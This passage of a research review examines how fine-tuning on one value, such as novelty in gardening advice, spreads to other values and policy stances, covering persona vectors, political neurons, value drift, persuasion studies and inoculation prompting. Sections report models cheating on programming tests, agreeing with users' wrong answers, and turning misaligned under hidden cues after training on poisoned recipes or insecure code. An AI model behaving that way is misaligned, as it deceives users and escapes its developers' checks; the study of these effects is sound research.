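The researchers then tried to predict, before training, which values would move together. For each value, they had the model write responses that follow it and others that oppose it, recorded the model's internal activity during each, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one value should move the other.

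Persona vectors were among the best predictors of how training on one value shifts others. The best methods based on the model's internal activity reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured spread, compared with 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions. Comparing example responses instead of descriptions worked much better, but still less well than using internal activity. A measure that assumes value A moves value B as much as B moves A could score at most 0.89, so much of the spread remains unexplained.

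The names of values are therefore a poor guide to which ones move together in training. The similarity between "prefers new methods in the garden" and "prefers new policies in the city" is almost no evidence that training on the first will move the second. Before fine-tuning, researchers could compute a vector for each preference in the model and compare them. This would probably predict the effect of training better than putting five examples in a prompt, which did not show most of the effect of right-leaning economics answers in the experiments of Graham and colleagues.

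Which values moved together also varied with the training method. Patterns of spread correlated at 0.87 or more between different models trained the same way, but only at 0.58 to 0.69 between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The two methods also used different data, so the algorithm may not be the cause. Still, the same gardening advice could move different values depending on whether it is given as example answers or as pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

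Several of the 66 values resemble openness or caution:

- defaulting to caution in novel or unclear situations
- keeping to conventional, expected behaviour
- preferring reversible outcomes to irreversible ones
- exploring hypothetical scenarios constructively

Most of these values concern the assistant's own conduct. Caution in novel situations, for example, means declining to guess, and a model can decline to guess about a user's request while supporting a new bus network. The preference for reversible outcomes is closer to policy. A model with that preference would favour a one-year trial of minibuses and be less inclined to support selling the land under the bus depot, while a model attached to tradition would resist both changes. A test of the tradition copy should include both reversible and irreversible changes, since training on advice to stick with proven remedies could produce either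 attachment to tradition or a preference for reversible outcomes. The study's data are public, so anyone can also check whether training on caution moved the preference for reversible outcomes.

The researchers also grouped 266 values from real conversations with Claude by their persona vectors. The four groups concern good relationships, rigour, the welfare of society, and integrity, with no division between old and new. This grouping matched the measured spread better than an existing one based on theories of human values, including Schwartz's. But the values they trained on describe how an assistant should behave, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether openness and tradition are opposites inside a model.

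### From survey ratings to moral judgments

Tone is hard to rule out when the training answers are written in prose. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used single-digit answers in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They started with 594 first-person statements expressing Schwartz's ten values. One achievement statement, for example, describes a person who is keen to aim high and works hard to get there. They trained three open models to rate how much each statement motivates them, from 1 to 6. The training answer was always 1 for one target value and the model's usual rating for the other nine. They also trained a control copy on its usual ratings for all ten values.

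On statements absent from training, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for other values changed by at most 0.6. To see whether anything else had changed, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A reader who values security highly should side with the writer, so a model trained to rate security low should do so less. GPT-4o made these predictions, and human annotators found them mostly reasonable.

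The score adds the probability that moves toward the predicted verdict to the probability that moves away from its opposite, and gives half credit for probability that moves to the remaining verdict. If 10 percentage points moved straight from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong", as predicted, the score would be 20. The table shows some of the results.

| Value rated low in training | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
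|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Security | 500 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 8.9 | 24.8 | 29.5 |
| Tradition | 31 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −1.4 |
| All ten values, weighted by posts | 2,902 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 18.3 |

Training on digit answers therefore changed judgments about quarrels, usually in the predicted direction. The answers had no tone to imitate, and the control copy had learned the same format, so imitated style can't explain the change. But the statements named the values openly, so this tested stated principles rather than implicit framing. Much of the average for Qwen also comes from security.

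Of these values, stimulation (novelty and excitement) and tradition are the closest to a stance toward change. Lowering stimulation moved all three models in the predicted direction, and lowering tradition moved none of them. With 13 and 31 posts, this is only a hint. If the same held for gardening advice, almost all of the transfer effect would come from the novelty copy rather than the tradition copy. But the gardening sets would raise a value rather than lower one, and raising values had weaker effects here, perhaps because the models already rated most of them highly.

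Conformity is the most instructive failure because the ratings fell as intended but the moral judgments did not change to match. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements was the cause. Statements about conformity mostly describe restraint, such as following an organisation's protocols, while those about self-direction more often describe doing something. The researchers' count of restraint words exaggerates this contrast because the list includes "tradition", "customs" and "safe", which are hard to avoid in statements about those values.

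A rewriting experiment gives better evidence. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements as actions, the average score turned from negative to positive in all three models, though the change in Qwen was less certain. Rewriting statements of self-direction, benevolence and universalism in a more static form lowered the scores in all three. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me" became "Clear personal goals in education are important". GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the value in each statement, so changes this large suggest that models learn something narrower than the named value, such as a readiness to act.

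The gardening sets could easily contain the same difference. Novelty advice is to install, try and switch, while traditional advice is often to leave the soil alone or wait until May. The novelty copy might then shift more because its advice is more active. Designers can prevent this by giving both sets the same share of active remedies, such as spreading straw in the traditional set and burying a sensor in the novelty set.

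Nie and colleagues also had some of the trained models play text-based adventure games that reward completed goals. Training that lowered achievement reduced all three models' game scores, so it affected a series of choices as well as single verdicts. Lowering power had mixed results, perhaps because the survey statements described legitimate influence while the games recorded harmful power-seeking. A shift thus seems easier to detect when the test closely resembles the trained value, so the effect of tomato advice on bus policy may be hard to detect.

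### Neurons that shift political stance

Behavioural tests show which values move together but not what connects them. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* describes a search for the connection in individual neurons, the small units inside a model's layers that become more or less active as it processes text. The researchers used the partisan dataset of Chen and colleagues, which covers six topics. For each topic, they trained one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They then fed identical text to both copies and scored each neuron $i$ by how differently it behaved:

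$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(r_{ij} - l_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ and $l_{ij}$ are the neuron's activity in the right-leaning and left-leaning copies at word-piece $j$, and $N$ is the number of word-pieces in the responses. The researchers kept the top 5% of neurons for each topic. They called those on all six lists, about 4.35% of all neurons, general political neurons. They called the rest of each list, about 0.65% of all neurons, topic-specific, although by their formula a neuron on five of the six lists would also count as specific.

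To test whether these neurons affect a model's stance, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activity from one model into another while it runs. They recorded the general neurons' activity in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted it into the original as it wrote. The original's answers moved to the right on all topics. Inserting the activity of neurons specific to one topic moved its answers mainly on that topic.

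The researchers then repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons' output weights frozen. They measured how far the model moved on the five topics absent from training, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical movement, averaged over the six training topics, fell from 0.63 to 0.42. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the movement. The paper reports a reduction of about 20% across four models, but for most of them this figure matches a fall of about 0.2 points on the scale. As a share of the original movement, the reduction was between 33% and 40%.

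So these neurons carry part of the spread from one topic to others, but most of it remained after freezing. Freezing roughly halved the shift on other topics in Llama 3.1 8B when the training topic was crime, but made little difference when it was science. Other parts of the model must also carry political stance, or compensate when these neurons can't change.

It is less certain whether the neurons represent political values. Nearly nine-tenths of the neurons on each topic's list were also on every other topic's list, which might mean that the model has a shared representation of politics. But some neurons may change a lot whenever two copies of the model are trained on different data. Comparing a copy trained on formal answers with one trained on casual answers would show how many of the same neurons turn up when the training data doesn't differ politically.

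The measure of stance has a similar weakness. The prompts asked for a politically slanted response, and GPT-4o mini labelled each response left or right. Neurons that produce partisan phrases could therefore be mistaken for neurons that encode partisan views, especially since most of them are in the model's last layers, close to the output. Forced-choice questions would help to distinguish the two.

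### Trained-in and prompted values

A model can express a value because of its training or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* whether the two work in the same way inside the model. They collected responses to thousands of real user queries, once without any instruction about values and once with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. In each condition, they compared the model's internal activity for responses that expressed the value and responses that did not. The comparisons gave two directions for each value, one from training and one from prompting.

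The two directions overlapped without being the same. To isolate what is unique to the trained-in direction $v_t$, Han and colleagues subtracted the part of it that lies along the prompted direction $v_p$:

$$v_t' = v_t - \frac{v_t \cdot v_p}{v_p \cdot v_p}\, v_p$$

Adding either full direction to the model's activity made it express the value more strongly on questionnaires. Directions taken from English responses also worked in other languages, so they must capture more than English phrasing.

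The part unique to trained-in values made the vocabulary of responses more varied, while the part unique to prompted values made the model follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. This may help explain why Graham and colleagues got different results from prompting and training with the same slant. A prompted model is partly following an instruction, so it might stop showing the slant where the instruction no longer seems to apply.

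Here "trained-in" refers to values the models already had from ordinary training, not values added by fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The study therefore doesn't show where in the model a preference learned from gardening advice would end up. It does suggest a way to find out, which is to measure how far fine-tuning moves the novelty copy along each stimulation direction and the tradition copy along each tradition direction.

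### What a shared direction can contain

Internal measurements can show that the same change inside a model affects many topics, which a questionnaire cannot show directly. If researchers found a direction inside the model that training on gardening advice had strengthened, and strengthening it in the original model raised support for new policies, they would have a causal link between the two subjects. That would count against the possibility that the fine-tuned model had learned separate habits for gardening and politics, but it would not show that the link is a preference for new things.

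A direction comes from a contrast between two sets of text, so it includes everything that consistently differs between them. If the responses in favour of new remedies are also chattier, steering the model along the direction changes both its support for new remedies and its chattiness. The experiment then can't show which of them changed the policy answers.

The subtraction used by Han and colleagues can remove a known confound. Suppose the novelty copy's internal change has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with a direction for liking new things and 0.40 with a direction for casual tone, and the two directions have a similarity of 0.60 with each other. (These numbers are invented.) After removing the casual part from the novelty direction, the similarity becomes

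$$\frac{0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.40}{\sqrt{1 - 0.60^2}} \approx 0.33$$

About a third of the apparent match with novelty came from tone. This estimate is only as accurate as the tone direction, which researchers would need to derive from casual and formal texts that make the same recommendations.

A persona is harder to subtract. Liking new things is part of being an early adopter, so removing the early adopter's direction would also remove some of the value the study is trying to measure. A better test would be to strengthen the novelty direction in the starting model and ask about things on which the persona and the value differ. If the model starts describing itself as a young city dweller, and supports free buses but not school vouchers, the direction carries a persona. If support for new policies from both left and right rises and nothing else about the speaker changes, a general preference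 for the new is more likely. A persona whose only consistent trait was that preference would still meet the definition of value transfer.

Researchers could also block the direction during training, as Nadaf and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did in their experiments. If the novelty copy still learned to recommend moisture sensors but no longer differed from the tradition copy on bus policy, that would mean the blocked direction carried the shift. If the copy also stopped recommending the sensors, the block would have kept it from learning the advice at all, and researchers would learn nothing about how the effect spreads.

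## What deployed assistants show, and what it means for their reliability

Researchers trained most of the models discussed so far for experiments. Companies train assistants for customers, in several stages and on far more varied data, and outsiders can seldom trace an assistant's habit to its cause. OpenAI has traced its own models' habit of mentioning goblins and published what it found.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

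According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models used the words in metaphors. By the time of GPT-5.4, an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had standing instructions to use language playfully, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

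The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach the personality, rewarding answers that sounded suitably nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet over the course of training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without those instructions.

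Reuse of the models' own writing probably made this worse. Some of the rewarded playful answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. The model's answers then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which made the word more likely again, this time without any nerdy context. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. That model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI resorted to for its coding tool, Codex, never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

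The trait that spread here was stylistic, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a model that mentions goblins more often in its metaphors gives different recommendations. But the case does show that a trait rewarded under one condition can appear under others in a commercial product, and that later training can strengthen it. OpenAI also took months to find the cause, even though the word "goblin" is easy to search for. A slight preference for new policies could be harder to find because no single word would reveal it.

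### Values over a full course of training

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances throughout both stages. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

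Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances early. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely affected neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to the style of the answers. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, while synthetic data like Alpaca tends to be too agreeable. The Alpaca models may therefore have learned to agree with proposals in general, which reversed policy questions can distinguish from support for immigration.

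Preference training on two standard datasets changed the model's stances much less, though one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues think the chosen and rejected answers in such data express values that are too similar. To test this, they generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points when the pairs favoured the side the model already leaned toward. When the pairs favoured the other side, it moved the model only partway there. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, had almost no effect with the same pairs. The gardening pairs would always contrast a new remedy with an old one, so they would give DPO a strong signal, though only about gardening.

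Another group of researchers followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released every stage of its training. They tested the model at each stage with 43,960 requests, each of which set two of 265 values against each other, and ranked the values by how often the model favoured them. The ranking changed most during instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), and least during the final reinforcement learning. The model became safer after instruction tuning, then less safe after DPO.

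This seems to contradict the finding that standard preference training changes little. The difference in preference data may be enough to explain it. The test may also exaggerate the changes, because for some values the highest-rated answers were refusals, so a model that refuses less will score lower on all of those values at once. When the researchers rebuilt the test to avoid refusals, the changes were still related to refusal, but less closely. In the novelty copy, a general loss of caution could therefore look like a change in many separate values.

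The same researchers tried to predict value changes from the training data. For a model trained on buggy code, comparing the meaning of the texts did not work, but comparing the model's internal activity worked moderately well. A random-looking programming exercise apparently gives the model information that the exercise's subject doesn't reveal. They also found that 1% of a dataset gave about the same prediction as all of it, so the relevant signal must have been spread widely through the data. If a slant toward novelty is spread the same way, deleting a few suspicious answers about slugs won't remove it.

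Finished assistants also differ politically from raw models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave American survey questions to the raw and assistant versions of three models. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4, assistant training moved Qwen 2.5 left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 by 1.0. Ordinary assistant training can therefore move a model's policy stances a long way, at least between left and right.

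### What a preference for the new does to an assistant's work

Coding tasks offer a way to measure the practical effect of such a preference. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. The six tasks included packing circles into a square and playing the number game 2048. Some agents had a file of instructions, based on Schwartz's openness to change, that told them to prefer a bold transformation to a safe tweak. Others had instructions based on conservation, on one of two other groups of values, or on no values.

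The researchers compared final scores with Cliff's delta, which for two groups of runs is

$$\delta = P(\text{openness scores higher}) - P(\text{conservation scores higher})$$

Over all six tasks, $\delta$ was 0.58, which means an openness run beat a conservation run in about 79% of pairings, ignoring ties. In a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, $\delta$ was 1, so every openness run beat every conservation run. On the 2048 task there was no difference. Openness runs also did better than runs with no values, and conservation runs did worse.

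The agents also built different programs. In the polygon task, every conservation agent kept a column-based search method, while every openness agent used one of two other methods. Openness programs were longer and more complex, and they got lower average maintainability ratings on the two tasks where reviewers rated the code. A higher puzzle score therefore doesn't prove that openness is better in general, and a hospital with a working billing system, for example, might prefer the conservation agent.

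Liang and colleagues changed the agents' instructions but did not train the agents. Their experiment shows what an openness value can do once an agent has it, but gives no evidence that gardening advice could produce one. When the researchers gave the 2048 agents a fixed game engine and let them adjust only its settings, the values made much less difference. With the cheaper model Claude Haiku, the advantage of openness disappeared. These results suggest that a shifted stance should matter most in capable assistants that have many choices left to make, such as one that drafts a transport plan from scratch.

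### The reliability argument

A fine-tuned assistant could be reliable at its job and unreliable elsewhere. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Developers test an assistant mainly on the kind of work they trained it for.
2. A shift in its stance toward change would lie outside that work.
3. People ask it about things outside that work.
4. A steady tilt is hard to notice in any single answer.

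If all four are true, an assistant can pass its developer's tests and still give tilted advice to people who can't see the tilt.

Small companies probably test their assistants mainly within the training domain. A garden centre would check whether its assistant can tell blight from drought, but would have little reason to ask it about buses. Large AI companies test much more widely, but their tests also have gaps. OpenAI noticed the goblins because users complained and a safety researcher had seen a few, not because an evaluation score fell.

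The claim that a shift extends beyond the training domain has the least support, because nobody has shown that a slant toward novelty spreads from gardening to policy. The argument therefore covers only what would follow if it did spread, and is a reason to test whether it does.

How often people ask about other subjects depends on the product. A chatbot on a garden centre's website may answer only questions about plants, while a general assistant fine-tuned on gardening advice will get all sorts of questions. Aldahoul and colleagues found 1,019 political conversations in a collection of real ChatGPT chats. Some policy questions are also close to gardening. A customer might ask whether the council should ban a common weedkiller, or replace allotments with a shared community farm. If the training affects policy answers at all, the effect is likely to be stronger on these questions than on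 questions about school exams.

Arithmetic supports the claim about single answers. In the earlier invented example, the novelty copy supported new options 54% of the time and the tradition copy 44%. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance. With independent answers, the number of questions needed for each copy is

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.54 \times 0.46 + 0.44 \times 0.56}{(0.54 - 0.44)^2} \approx 390$$

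A developer can ask 390 questions in an afternoon, while a resident who asks one copy of the assistant about the minibuses has no other answers to compare its answer with.

### Whether slanted assistants change users' minds

People seem to miss slants in practice. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues, published in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants. They wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, some with an AI tool that offered to finish their sentences and that the researchers had told which side to favour. On a five-point scale, people who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its side than people who wrote alone, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not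 prevent the shift. About three-quarters of those with the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Earlier experiments with chatbots suggest the same. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) summarises the study as finding that participants moved significantly toward the model's opinions and choices.

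In all of these experiments, researchers had made the assistant biased on purpose. Aldahoul and colleagues compared deliberate bias with an assistant's natural lean. In their experiment, 1,523 Americans had three-minute conversations with models about gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked the models with the most liberal and most conservative measured positions. They told some models to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic. Models told to argue moved people's answers by more than 10 percentage points relative to models told only to stay on topic. The latter had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the margin of error was small enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

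That is the best evidence against the worry, because a novelty copy would have no instruction to argue for anything. But another study found an effect on readers' opinions without such an instruction. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of the 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. According to a press release, *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read versions by GPT-4o and Wikipedia. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says that accurate answers can influence opinions even when nobody has prompted the chatbot to persuade, and that the effects are modest but could add up for frequent users.

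Familiarity with the subject may explain the difference. Most Americans have heard about gun control for years, but few have a firm opinion about a strike in 1919, and probably few have one about on-demand minibuses. If familiarity is the reason, an assistant's tilt toward new policies would most affect opinions on local and technical questions, where people have few other sources.

Knowing about a bias can help people resist it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read a warning about political bias. Some of the warnings said its training data favoured the opposing party, which is more specific than a notice that the AI can make mistakes. A warning about a bias toward new things might not work as well, since few people see novelty as the opposing side.

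An assistant can also affect decisions without changing anyone's opinion. If a council officer asks for five ways to save money on transport and the novelty copy lists five pilot schemes, the council may never discuss keeping the current timetable. None of these experiments measured this effect.

### Three objections

Even a slight leaning in a model could matter because many people use the same model. If 200 councils asked about similar minibus schemes, the invented novelty copy would support about 108 of them and the tradition copy about 88. Unlike the leanings of 200 human advisers, one model's leaning would not partly cancel out. The combined effect matters only if councils give the answers real weight, and the null result for natural conversations is a reason to doubt that they would on familiar issues. For a single resident, the effect is probably too small to matter, since a slight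 liking for new things does little harm and people have other advisers.

A better objection is that companies mix narrow data with much other data, which weakens a slant, as it did in the right-leaning economics experiment. However, a standard test after mixing may understate the problem that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

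Mixing insecure code with helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, did not remove the problem either.

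These experiments concern harmful behaviour, and a stance toward change may not behave the same way. But a gardening set diluted with general data has the same structure as the recipes, with a slant in only one recognisable part. A copy trained on it might be neutral about buses but still favour change when someone asks about parks or allotments. Mixing in general data is still worth doing, since Dubiński and colleagues say that it often reduces misalignment even when the cues are present.

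The last objection is that developers want models to generalise, because fine-tuning would be almost useless if it affected only the training questions. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on 200 careful answers hopes it will answer other questions carefully too. A seller of garden technology may also be happy for its assistant to favour new things, and the coding agents did better when they had that value.

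This is true, but a company that wants its model to generalise from tomatoes to slugs has chosen that behaviour and can test it. Nobody has chosen for the model to generalise from tomatoes to tax, and this affects customers who ask an apparently neutral assistant about a public matter. The objection does show that developers can't solve the problem by suppressing all generalisation. They need a way to keep some effects of training and remove others.

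### Checks open to a developer

Some quick measures fall short. Previewing a dataset by putting five of its examples in a prompt missed most of the effect of fine-tuning on right-leaning economics, and freezing political neurons left most of the spread to other topics in place.

The most informative check is to train copies of the model on opposed and neutral datasets, with several runs of each. A company usually has only one dataset, but it can create the opposed one by having a model rewrite the answers to recommend established remedies, and the neutral one by mixing the two versions. This check can reveal a slant only on the dimension that the company reverses. If the original and rewritten answers both favour expensive remedies, for example, all the copies will develop the same preference for them, and comparing the copies with one another won't reveal it. Comparing them with the starting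 model would reveal the shift but not its cause.

Testing the model on policy questions from outside the domain takes less work because it needs no extra training, but the questions may lack whatever brings out the shift. Given the results on poisoned recipes, it may help to add versions that resemble the training data, such as a bus question from someone who has just asked about tomatoes, or one about buses to a garden show. Even a long list of questions will miss effects on tasks like drafting an agenda. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that each assistant had its own political alignment, which could change from one version to the next, so a company that moves its gardening data to a newer model has to test again.

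The third option, inoculation prompting, is meant to prevent the shift. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training, then removes the instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

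Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a model is told to speak Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training has less to correct. In the training-step equation given earlier, the instruction shrinks the gap $\mathcal{G}$ for that trait but not for others. The method also worked on harmless-looking data that expressed unpopular tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the resulting misalignment. The models still expressed those tastes, apparently because the instruction described the broad trait of malice and not the tastes themselves.

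For the novelty set, the instruction might be "You prefer new things to established ones in every area of life". Ideally, the copy would learn to recommend moisture sensors without becoming more likely to favor minibuses. But it could also fail to learn the gardening advice, since the instruction accounts for that too. In the Spanish experiment, the trait named in the instruction disappeared even though every training answer had shown it. Nobody has tried the method on a stance toward change.

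In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four problems, including cheating on programming tests and agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four without much loss of ability. Instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better, which gives developers a way to choose an instruction. But small differences in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

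The main limitation, which Wichers and colleagues acknowledge, is that the developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour beforehand. A developer is likely to miss an implicit slant. If a garden centre has never noticed that its answers favour new remedies, it won't write an instruction about novelty.

Even after inoculation, some prompts can bring back the shift. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when it had the opposite meaning. In the control experiment that presented insecure code as teaching material, the trained GPT-4.1 was also misaligned when the user mentioned an educational purpose. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar cues when inoculation happens at an earlier stage of training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation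 Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity inside the model predicts how strongly a prompt brings back the behavior better than similarity of wording does, so a developer can't easily identify the risky prompts by reading them. A customer who writes "I'm not one for new things, but what about these minibuses?" might bring back the preference that the inoculation was meant to contain.

A newer version of the method reduces this risk. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, left 5% of the training examples free of the unwanted trait and paired them with varied ordinary prompts instead of the instruction. They repeated these clean examples to make up a quarter of the training. In all six experiments, which included sycophancy and a poetic style, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with plain inoculation. On average, the models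 also kept more of the desired behaviour.

The developer has to be sure that the clean examples are clean, since the benefit shrank when the researchers let flawed ones in. Checking for an implicit slant is harder than checking for capital letters, because a single answer hardly shows the slant. A reviewer of the gardening set would have to pick answers that recommend the established remedy where a new one was available. A set that favours novelty strongly enough to cause concern may contain very few such answers.
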